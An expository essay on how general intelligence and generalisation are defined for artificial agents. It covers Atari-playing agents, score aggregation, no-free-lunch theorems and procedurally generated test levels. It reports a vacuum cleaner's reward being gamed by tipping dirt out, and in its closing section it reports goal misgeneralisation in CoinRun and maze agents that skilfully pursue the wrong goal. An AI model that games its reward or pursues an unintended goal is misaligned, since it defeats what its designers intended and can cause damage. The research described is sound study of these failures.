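# Defining general intelligence and generalisation in artificial agents

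## What agents, tasks and generalisation are

Researchers who study artificial agents disagree about whether general intelligence is competence over a wide range of tasks or the ability to acquire such competence. Generalisation, a related and slightly less disputed term, means success on cases that were not part of a system's training. Psychologists have proposed definitions of intelligence for about a century and computer scientists for several decades, but neither group has settled on one. They disagree partly about facts concerning minds and machines, and partly because they use the same words for different things. Defining terms carefully can resolve the second kind of disagreement.

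One example can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose a company trains a floor-cleaning robot in one house. For some weeks, the robot drives around the rooms while a learning program adjusts its behaviour according to how clean the floors are. The company then puts the robot on sale.

### The robot and its task

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot vacuum cleaner's observation is what its camera and dirt sensor detect at a given moment, and its actions are driving, turning and sucking. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action from what it has observed so far. In principle, one could write the policy as a table that lists an action for every possible history of observations,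 but for any real robot the table would be enormous. Russell and Norvig's example is a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, whose policy fits into a sentence: if the current square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square.

An agent's environment is everything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's wheels, motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are part of its body. So does the reward, the number that scores the agent's success, even if a chip inside the robot computes it. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could set its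 own reward at will would have no task.

Sutton and Barto cut time into steps. At step t the robot receives a description of its situation, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ; one step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new situation, Sₜ₊₁. A cleaning run that ends at step T earns the total

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

which they call the return. The agent's goal is to make the expected value of G as large as possible ("expected" because dirt falls partly by chance).

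A task consists of an environment, or a family of similar ones such as private houses, and a rule for giving reward. The rule has to be chosen carefully, because it determines which policies do well. Russell and Norvig observe that if the vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, its best policy is to clean the floor, tip the dirt out and clean it again. Giving it one point per clean square per time step works better. Under that rule, if clean squares stay clean, no policy beats the toy cleaner's one-sentence policy. If the cleaner also loses a point for every move, the same policy does badly, because the cleaner keeps moving between two clean squares for ever.

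A task distribution is a set of tasks with a weight or probability on each, and an agent's score over the distribution is the weighted average of its expected returns, w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … . A robot that can clean floors but can't find lost keys scores well if cleaning has a weight of 0.9 and finding keys has a weight of 0.1, but badly if the weights are swapped. Much of the dispute over general intelligence is about how to choose the weights. The cases within one task can be weighted in the same way, such as the mornings in the training house with their different patterns of crumbs.

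### Four things called generalisation

The robot did well in training. Whether it generalises depends on what happens afterwards, and people use the word "generalise" for at least four different outcomes.

The mildest form of generalisation is to *new cases from the training distribution*, such as another morning in the house where a cleaning robot was trained. The crumbs are in new places, but the same household dropped them. A researcher can test for this generalisation by holding some mornings back from training. The generalisation gap is performance on the training cases minus performance on the held-out ones. A robot that had only memorised where the dirt was on forty particular mornings would show a large gap.

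Next, the company sells the robot to a family with thick carpets and a long corridor. The reward rule is the same, so it is convenient to call this the same task, but the cases now come from a *changed distribution*. A variant of one of Sutton and Barto's examples shows how a sound policy can fail here. Their robot collects empty drink cans. Each can earns it 1 point, and a flat battery, which means waiting for rescue, costs it 3. Suppose that the battery is low and the robot searches on regardless. If it avoids running flat with probability β, and finds r cans on average when it does, the expected reward for that step is

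βr − 3(1 − β).

Suppose r is 2 and β takes the following invented values. Searching on a low battery earns an average of 1.5 points in a compact house, where β is 0.9, but loses an average of half a point in a house with long corridors, where β is 0.5. It was a good habit in the first house, and tests on any number of held-out mornings there would have confirmed that.

*Transfer to a different task* changes the reward. Suppose the owner now wants the robot to patrol for water leaks. Its skill at getting round chair legs is still useful, but it no longer needs to stop at every crumb. How much carries over depends on what the robot learned. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with Alice and Beth, who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies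 a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour, or even lay out the streets of another town. A test that includes only familiar journeys can therefore rank Alice first.

The last case is *learning a new task after deployment*. Suppose that, months after buying the robot, its owner fits an arm to it and wants it to sort laundry. It does very badly on the first evening, and the test is whether it has improved by the end of the week. Transfer concerns how much earlier learning helps with a new task, whereas here the robot has to do the learning itself after deployment. A robot that stops learning from experience once it leaves the factory can still show transfer, but it can't improve at sorting laundry in this way.

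In each of these cases, "new" could mean new only to the system or new to its developers as well. The long corridor may be new to the robot but familiar to its engineers, who wrote a rule for corridors before they shipped it. Its success there would then be due to their foresight. Only a case that is new to the developers too rules out a solution that somebody put in beforehand. François Chollet later built this requirement into his tests of machine intelligence.

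The sphex wasp shows the difference between a situation that is new to an agent and one that is new to the process that produced it. Russell and Norvig describe how the wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this through dozens of interventions. Evolution plays the role here that developers play for an artificial agent. Every burrow is new to the wasp, but she manages them all because such burrows were part of the conditions in which her behaviour evolved. She fails to adapt to the entomologist's interference, which was not part of those conditions.

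### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

The wasp has a skill but cannot acquire another when it fails. Having a skill and being able to learn new ones are separate in machines too. One robot might leave the factory with plans of every house in the city, while a second leaves with none but can map any house in an afternoon. The first will do better on the first morning, and a test held only then cannot show which robot could cope with a house for which no plan exists. If Anyone Builds It argues that generality should be assessed by how much a system learns, not how much it knows, which favours the second robot.

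That advice is hard to follow because no system learns from nothing. What a system assumes or knows before it meets a task is usually called its prior, whether engineers built it in or the system learned it earlier. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. They also concede that an agent with no initial knowledge would have to act at random, so it is reasonable to supply some. Anyone measuring the ability to learn must therefore decide how much of a system's performance to credit to its prior.

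Under the definition above, an agent can learn without changing its policy, although in everyday speech learning does change it. The table has a row for every history, including those that contain a week of failed attempts at laundry, and a robot learns if its actions improve as its history gets longer. A definition stated purely in terms of performance can therefore claim to cover learning without mentioning it.

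### Company in the house

If the owner buys a second robot from a different manufacturer, and it behaves in a fixed way, the first robot can treat it as part of the environment. Sutton and Barto's formalism represents the environment as a set of probabilities, p(s′, r | s, a), which give the chance of each next situation s′ and reward r, given the present situation s and the action a. Because the second robot's behaviour is fixed, these probabilities don't change, and the first robot can learn them with enough experience.

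When a second robot that learns joins the first, the environment no longer responds in a fixed way. The first robot always gives way in the hall. By the fifth week the second has learned this and no longer slows down, so the same action in the same hall brings a different response. The formalism still holds if the state s includes everything the second robot has learned, since Sutton and Barto require the state to contain whatever in the past makes a difference to the future. But the first robot cannot observe what the second has learned, and what the second learns depends on what the first does. A single-agent setting has one learner; when there are several, each is part of the others' environment. A separate term, social generalisation, covers success with partners or opponents that an agent did not meet in training.

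### Some seventy definitions

Most definitions of intelligence leave out the second robot. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They vary widely. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", which makes it purely the ability to acquire skill, while V. A. C. Henmon included both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge already possessed. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, and Roger Schank as getting better over time.

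Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its environment, relates to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", the informal idea behind their universal intelligence.

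They identified the three features by reading through the list, and they don't count how many definitions share each one. Their summary also favours some definitions over others. They say learning is implicit in the summary because it helps an agent succeed in many environments, whereas Woodrow and Schank equated intelligence with learning. The summary leaves out the social element of several definitions. Anne Anastasi tied intelligence to survival and advancement within a particular culture, and Howard Gardner tied it to problems and products that some culture values.

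### Where the term AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with general intelligence, usually judged by comparison with humans. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud, who was worried about an arms race, meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence.

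The phrase spread from a suggestion by Shane Legg, who later collected the definitions. In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. As he recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he emailed his friends for title suggestions, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards.

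The term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task. Goertzel's working title had been "Real AI", but he dropped it because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He also decided against "strong AI", which philosophers already used for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed a poor description of Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess.

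Deep Blue helped prompt researchers to adopt the term "artificial general intelligence". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term was popularised by researchers who thought their field had narrowed to mastering one game at a time. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI in those years, remembers it in the same article as a pejorative that dismissed everyone else's work as frivolous. She adds that some of the narrow work, including game-playing, later helped advance the whole field.

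General and narrow systems differ in breadth, which is independent of how well they perform. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. The cleaning robot could clean better than any human and still be narrow. Yet many people now say AGI when they mean a superhuman machine. Others associate the term with learning. Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence* says an AGI can learn a great variety of domains, including some it knew nothing about when it was switched on. A machine could pass many tests of present skill without being able to learn after deployment in this way.

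The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, because cognitive abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. This is a good argument against complete generality, but Goertzel had already accepted that every real system will be better at some problems than at others. He claimed only that some systems are more general than others, which is hard to deny. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a variant of the algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo also set records at chess and excelled at Atari video games. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this comparison but acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of what "more general" means. The term AGI therefore means little without a definition, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points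 out that executives of Nvidia and OpenAI gave none when they announced its arrival in September 2026.

Three questions are still open once the words are clear:

1. What does a task-based definition leave open? One can say exactly whether the robot has improved at cleaning this house and still have no idea what else it could do or learn.
2. What makes the intelligence of a single agent hard to define? Someone must choose and weight the tasks, decide to whom they should be new, and settle how much credit goes to the prior.
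3. Where does social intelligence fit? It might be one part of general intelligence, a separate ability, the source from which general intelligence grew, or a property of groups that no single member has.

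## Mitchell's definition of machine learning and the Atari agents

Researchers more or less agree on a definition of learning, unlike general intelligence. Tom Mitchell gave it in his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, and teaching material such as Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* still uses it. It has three parts: a class of tasks T, a way P of measuring performance, and some experience E. A program learns if its score on P at those tasks goes up as it gains more of E. In one of Mitchell's examples, the task is playing draughts, the measure is the percentage of games won, and the experience is practice games against itself.

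Mitchell's definition can be applied only after someone specifies the tasks T, the experience E and the performance measure P. A well-known series of Atari-playing agents shows how much depends on these choices.

### Forty-nine games and forty-nine networks

In February 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The paper describes the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, from the pixels on the screen and the score. At each step, a neural network takes in the last four screen images and estimates how much reward will follow each joystick action. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks a random one to keep exploring. It also stores what happened at each step. During training,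 the program draws random samples from this store and adjusts each estimate slightly towards the reward that came next plus the best estimate for the following screen.

In Mitchell's terms, E was about 38 days' worth of play at one game, T was scoring highly in that game, and P was the score on a scale that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives as

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

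Random button-pressing therefore scores 0%, and the human, a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, scores 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN averaged 401.2 points, the tester 31.8 and random play 1.7, giving DQN a score of 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past several hazards to reach a key before scoring any points, DQN scored no points, or 0%.

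Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more as comparable with the human. DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games, or 59%.

Google Research called DQN a "general purpose learning agent". That description fits the learning program, which used the same network design and settings for every game, but not the trained networks. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one trained on Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. The result meets Mitchell's definition whether T is a single game or all 49, so the definition doesn't distinguish a single network that can play all 49 games from 49 networks that can each play one.

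### Agent57

It took DeepMind five more years to pass the human benchmark on every game in the usual set, which had by then grown to 57. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) traced the persistent failures to two causes. In games like Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to score its first point, so an agent that repeats only rewarded actions has nothing to repeat. In Skiing, the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time, with a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so it is hard for an agent to work out which turn lowered its reward.

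Agent57 learns 32 policies together. They differ in the size of the bonus they receive for reaching unfamiliar situations and in how much weight they give to distant rewards. Before each play of a game, a controller chooses one policy, mostly favouring those that have recently brought high game scores. In several games it chose exploratory policies early in training and far-sighted, score-seeking ones later. In Skiing it quickly settled on a far-sighted policy.

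The agent needed 5 billion frames of play to pass the human benchmark in 51 games, and 78 billion to pass it in Skiing, which is about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. DeepMind still trained it separately on each game.

### Game-playing agents in 2026

Researchers have since built single networks that play many games. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) compared such generalists with single-game specialists on 41 Atari games. *NitroGen* (2026) trained one model to imitate human players, using 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games outside that collection, the model completed up to 52% more tasks than models trained from scratch. That figure is a best-case relative gain, which a rise from 20% of tasks to about 30% would produce. Unlike DeepMind's 2015 tests, however, the comparison measures whether practice at some games helps with others.

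General-purpose models can also play games without being trained on each one, though specialists are usually better. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 20 Atari games. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and each played every game in ten runs of 30 seconds. Public specialists, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single game, were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them. Most of the vision-language models now have stronger successors, so the gap may already be smaller.

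Scores of this kind depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and passes on its actions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey whose largest comparison spans 170 tasks in 34 games, includes results that change with the harness.

### Which tasks go on the list

Under Mitchell's definition, T can be any class of tasks. The researchers who assembled the Atari games into a test platform in 2013 had three reasons for choosing them, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues repeat: the games are varied, each is interesting enough to be representative of problems an agent might meet in practice, and an independent party made them. Independence matters most here because it stops experimenters from inventing tasks that suit their own agent, but it does not make the games representative of other kinds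 of tasks. All of them are video games with a score and a joystick, designed to entertain people, and none requires holding a conversation or planning next week's work.

Small changes to the list of games can change which agent is the first to beat the human benchmark in all of them. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a model it has learned, beat the benchmark in 51 of the 57 games. If the list had omitted the other six, MuZero would have been first, a few months before the agent that did beat the benchmark in every game. AtariBench chose its games partly for how well they separate one model from another. That makes sense for ranking models, but an average over such games is weak evidence of how models do on games in general.

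### How to combine the scores

Evaluating an agent on several tasks requires combining its scores into one. The usual options are the mean, the median and the capped mean, which counts every score above 100% as 100%. The following invented scores for three agents on five games show how much these measures can differ.

| Agent | Scores on five games (%) | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
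| A | 2,000, 90, 80, 70, 60 | 460 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 0, 0, 120, 130, 150 | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| C | 105, 105, 105, 105, 105 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

Agent A has the highest mean because of a single game. Agent B has the highest median, although it cannot play two of the games at all. Agent C is slightly better than the human at every game but ranks first only on the capped mean.

Real agents also rank differently depending on the measure. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that MuZero had a higher mean than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%) and a higher median (2,382% against 1,933%), but a lower capped mean (89.9% against 100%). MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider and no better than random play in Venture. The mean and median can also produce different rankings. Agent57 had a higher mean than R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent, but R2D2 had a higher median. The medians differed by only about two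 points in 1,900, which is practically a tie, although the paper's text claims that Agent57 was ahead on both measures.

The human scale gives the games unequal influence on the average. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so no agent can exceed about 108%. A perfect Skiing score therefore adds almost nothing to an average that also contains Beam Rider's 27,469%. A score above 100% also doesn't mean that an agent plays better than the best people. *GDI* (2021) points out that the human baseline is far below the best human players, and calls claims of superhuman performance based on it misleading.

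Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. They were mainly worried about the effect of chance on reported results. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of runs to imitate published results, which usually came from three or five runs. The median scores varied so much between samples that an algorithm reported as worse than another may well have been better. Estimating the median precisely would take 50 to 100 runs, which is more computation than most laboratories can manage.

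The interquartile mean is steadier and still in use. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) adopts it because easy games such as Breakout would otherwise inflate the average. But it ignores the bottom quarter of the scores, which is a drawback for measuring generality because that is where an agent's failures are. An agent could do very badly at a dozen of the 57 games without lowering its score. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores, which would at least leave the failures visible.

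### Practising the test

DeepMind tested its Atari agents on the same games they had trained on, from slightly varied starting positions. Mitchell's definition allows this because it does not require any test case to be new, although he discusses elsewhere in his book how closely the training examples should resemble the later test cases.

A lookup table can therefore learn. Suppose T is answering 100 multiplication questions, P is the share answered correctly, and E is seeing the answers one at a time. A program that only stores each answer improves from 0% to 100%. The program still learns if T covers all 8,100 multiplications of one two-digit number by another, because storing 100 answers raises P from 0% to 1.2%. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on Mitchell's book, gives the example of a database that answers queries better after its users have updated it.

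The same trick works in Atari. If the emulator contains no randomness, the same joystick moves always produce the same game, so an agent can get the same score every time by replaying the moves from one good game. Later researchers addressed this by testing agents on levels they had never played.

### A competence that nobody listed

Language models create the opposite difficulty, because they can do more than their T appears to contain. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), T was predicting the next piece of a text, E was a very large body of writing, and P was the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. After a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 also added two-digit numbers without error and got about 80% of three-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text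 for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17. They looked for just two ways of writing each sum, so they may have missed some, but memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

Addition was arguably part of T all along, since the training text contains sums and a model has to add to predict what follows an equals sign. But "predicting text" sounds like one task and includes many, such as translation and answering exam questions, so a task's name is a poor guide to what it involves. Mitchell's definition handles each of these tasks well enough once somebody has named it. If T is addition and P is the share of correct sums, GPT-3 has learned to add. However, the definition gives no basis for predicting how a system will do on a task that nobody has named yet, which is largely what people want to know when they ask whether the system is generally intelligent.

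### Letting T be every task

If all tasks count equally, putting every possible task into T does not repair the definition. A generally intelligent program would have to improve with experience on average over all of them, and no program can do this on cases it has not seen.

The smallest useful example is a lamp with two switches. The switches have four possible positions, and the lamp is either on or off in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Suppose a learner has seen three of the positions, and the lamp was off with both switches down and on with either one up alone. Two rules fit these observations. If the switches are wired in parallel, the lamp will be on when both are up, and if they are wired like the two switches on a staircase, it will be off. Either guess about the fourth position is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

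The same holds for any other observations. The three seen positions can show eight combinations of on and off, and each combination leaves two rules that disagree about the fourth position. Any method is therefore right for 8 of the 16 rules, whether it looks for patterns, always predicts against them, or tosses a coin.

David Wolpert proved the general result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). It concerns a learner that sees some of the input-output pairs of a function with finitely many possible inputs and outputs. Averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, the learner's expected error on the unseen inputs is the same whatever learning algorithm it uses. For yes/no functions, that error is one half. As in the lamp example, this is because for every function that agrees with the data and answers yes on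 some unseen input, there is another that differs only in answering no on that input.

### Whether general intelligence is therefore impossible

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, conclude from such theorems that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". They argue that intelligence involves learning as well as reasoning. One learning algorithm can beat another only by using prior knowledge about the situations it will meet, which must be a subset of all possible situations. So every learner has blind spots where another, perhaps simpler, algorithm would do better, and adding clever special cases only moves them. Learning has no universal method comparable to the universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Edmonds and Gershenson infer that intelligence is always relative to goals and surroundings and does not form a scale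 with humans at the top, noting that rats can be better than people at mazes.

They are right that a learner needs a prior, and right about the blind spots. But their conclusion also requires "general" to mean equally good across all logically possible situations, and hardly anybody uses the word that way. Weighting every function equally amounts to deciding each answer by a separate coin toss. The seen cases would then carry no information about the unseen ones, and people could not learn anything either. The theorem shows that nobody can predict coin tosses, but general intelligence was never supposed to include that ability.

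Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this reply in detail in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A list of 1,000 yes/no answers can be written as 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so programs that short can print fewer than one in a thousand of the possible lists. If all possible lists are weighted equally, practically all data is patternless. The data people actually collect is very different, and ordinary software compresses much of it easily.

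Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks share this bias towards simplicity. Language models assign more probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones, even before training, when their weights are random. A type of network designed for images also compressed data from apparently unrelated fields. If most real problems have simple structure, a single prior favouring simplicity can help with a very wide range of them, and a learner with that prior will do badly mainly on problems that never come up.

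This answers the claim of impossibility, but it leaves open how wide the range is. Two learners that both favour simplicity can still disagree, because many different rules are simple. Someone who has lived in a house with stairs will guess that the lamp is off when both switches are up, while someone who knows only that more switches usually mean more light will guess that it is on. Goldblum and colleagues also used datasets that people had thought worth collecting, and people seldom collect data in which they expect to find no pattern. Legg and Hutter had earlier built a preference for simplicity into their measure of intelligence by giving simpler environments more weight.

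Mitchell was defining a field, so none of this counts against him. He describes machine learning as the study of how to construct programs that improve automatically with experience, and he explicitly sets aside the everyday meaning of "learning". For that purpose, it does not matter that his definition also covers some databases. Wolpert's theorem is likewise not a problem for an engineer who wants a program to play draughts, because she has no interest in its average performance over all possible functions. She knows her T before she starts, whereas someone defining general intelligence has no particular task in mind.

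## Generalising to unseen game levels

Researchers can easily test an agent on cases it has never practised, though not on tasks that nobody has thought of. DeepMind scored each Atari agent on the game it had trained on, so it did not test them on unseen cases. Procedural generation makes such tests easy to create. A program builds each level of a game from a number called a seed, which determines the layout, obstacles and scenery. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are billions of seeds, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

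### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to test how well agents generalise to unseen levels. A character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward comes from a single coin at the far right. Touching any obstacle in between kills the character.

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level every time, about 2 million in all. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the agents had no further training on the test levels. The researchers ran the experiment with two neural networks, the three-layer design DeepMind had used for DQN and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions.

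| Training levels | DQN's network: practised levels | DQN's network: new levels | Deeper network: practised levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After practising on 100 levels, both kinds of agent solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones, a generalisation gap of about 33 percentage points. The deeper network cut the gap to about 2 points with 4,000 levels, whereas DQN's network needed 16,000. In a maze game, the deeper network with a memory added still had a gap of 12 points after 16,000 levels and needed 64,000 to reduce it to 1. The number of levels an agent needs to generalise well therefore depends on both the game and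 the network.

The gap between scores on practised and new levels can also shrink without the agent getting better at new levels. An agent that presses buttons at random has no gap. For DQN's network, the gap fell by 31 points as the number of practised levels rose from 100 to 16,000, but 10 of those points came from a lower score on the practised levels.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to the 16 games of the Procgen Benchmark, which include CoinRun. Agents memorised small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

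In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave the agents the same levels in the same order every time, roughly as an Atari game does. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the levels then came in a random order, the researchers found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A rising score on a fixed sequence of levels therefore cannot rule out that an agent has only memorised the game, though this result doesn't prove that the Atari agents had done so.

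A larger training set sometimes improved scores even on the levels used for training. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, agents averaged 10.4 points on their training levels when they had 1,600 of them and 15.2 when they had 409,600, even though they practised each level far less. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to act as a curriculum. Having to find methods that work across levels may also help an agent play each one better.

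Each of these agents learned a single game from scratch. The level counts are therefore a poor guide to how much practice a current general-purpose model would need, because it starts with much more prior knowledge.

### Contexts and how to divide them

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on unseen levels using a contextual Markov decision process. The context is whatever stays fixed during one episode but may differ in the next. In Procgen, it is the seed. In medicine, it could be the patient, because patients respond differently to the same treatment. The context can change the starting state, how the environment responds to actions, what the agent observes, and the reward.

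Let G(π, c) be the expected return of a policy π in context c, and let p(c) be the probability of that context within a set C. The policy's score on the set is

J(π, C) = Σ p(c) G(π, c),

where the sum runs over the contexts in C. The experimenter chooses one set for training and another for testing, and the generalisation gap is

J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

The formalism is still in use. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, treats gravity and friction as contexts that the agent cannot observe directly, while the reward rule stays the same.

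An agent's generalisation gap depends on how the training and test sets are chosen, because the formula takes both as given. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a world where friction and gravity can vary. In some training episodes friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the rest gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, since the agent has trained on that range. Testing at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 is what they call combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has met each value but never both at once. Testing at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 requires extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training ranges. The same policy could pass the first test and fail the other two.

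The jumping task in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the experimenter choose which kind of generalisation to test. An agent must jump over an obstacle that can stand in 26 places, on a floor that can have 11 heights, which makes 286 versions of the task. The versions left out of training test interpolation if the training versions are spread widely over this grid, and extrapolation if the training versions sit close together. Choosing the training versions at random gives a test like CoinRun's, where training and test versions come from the same distribution.

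Extrapolation is usually harder, but not always. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that in MountainCar, a simple task of driving a car up a hill, several algorithms succeeded more often under extreme settings than under settings within the training range. Some extreme settings can make the task easier, such as giving the car a very powerful engine.

An experimenter can't make these distinctions using seeds alone. Levels with nearby seeds are no more alike than levels with distant ones, so when a seed determines everything about a level, the experimenter can vary only the number of training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend games in which some features come from a seed and the experimenter controls others. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that generated levels can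 stop agents from memorising particular levels, but that agents can then overfit to the distribution of levels the generator produces. For example, CoinRun's generator always put the coin in the same place, so an agent could learn to rely on that position.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, at the right-hand end of every level. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin at random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Their skill at getting through levels had generalised, although they no longer did what their designers wanted.

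Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Both failures lower the return, so the size of the generalisation gap doesn't show which one occurred, but their consequences can be very different. A robot that can't cope with a new house will probably just stop, while one that copes well but has the wrong goal can use its skills to do a lot of damage.

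Agents that run to the end of a level still pick up many coins, because a coin often lies in their path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the standard agent missed a coin, it kept going right.

The training levels could not have taught the agent which goal its designers meant, because going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every level. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, since the coin would have been at the end of those too. The reward rule correctly gave reward only for coins, but the training set lacked a level where going to the right-hand end did not also lead to the coin.

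Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents learned to go for the coin wherever it was if its position had varied over the last fifth of the level during training. More variety was needed in a maze where a mouse must find cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

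In a further maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way. Its training favoured neither lines nor yellow objects, so whether this counts as "misgeneralisation" depends on which of the two its designers wanted it to seek.

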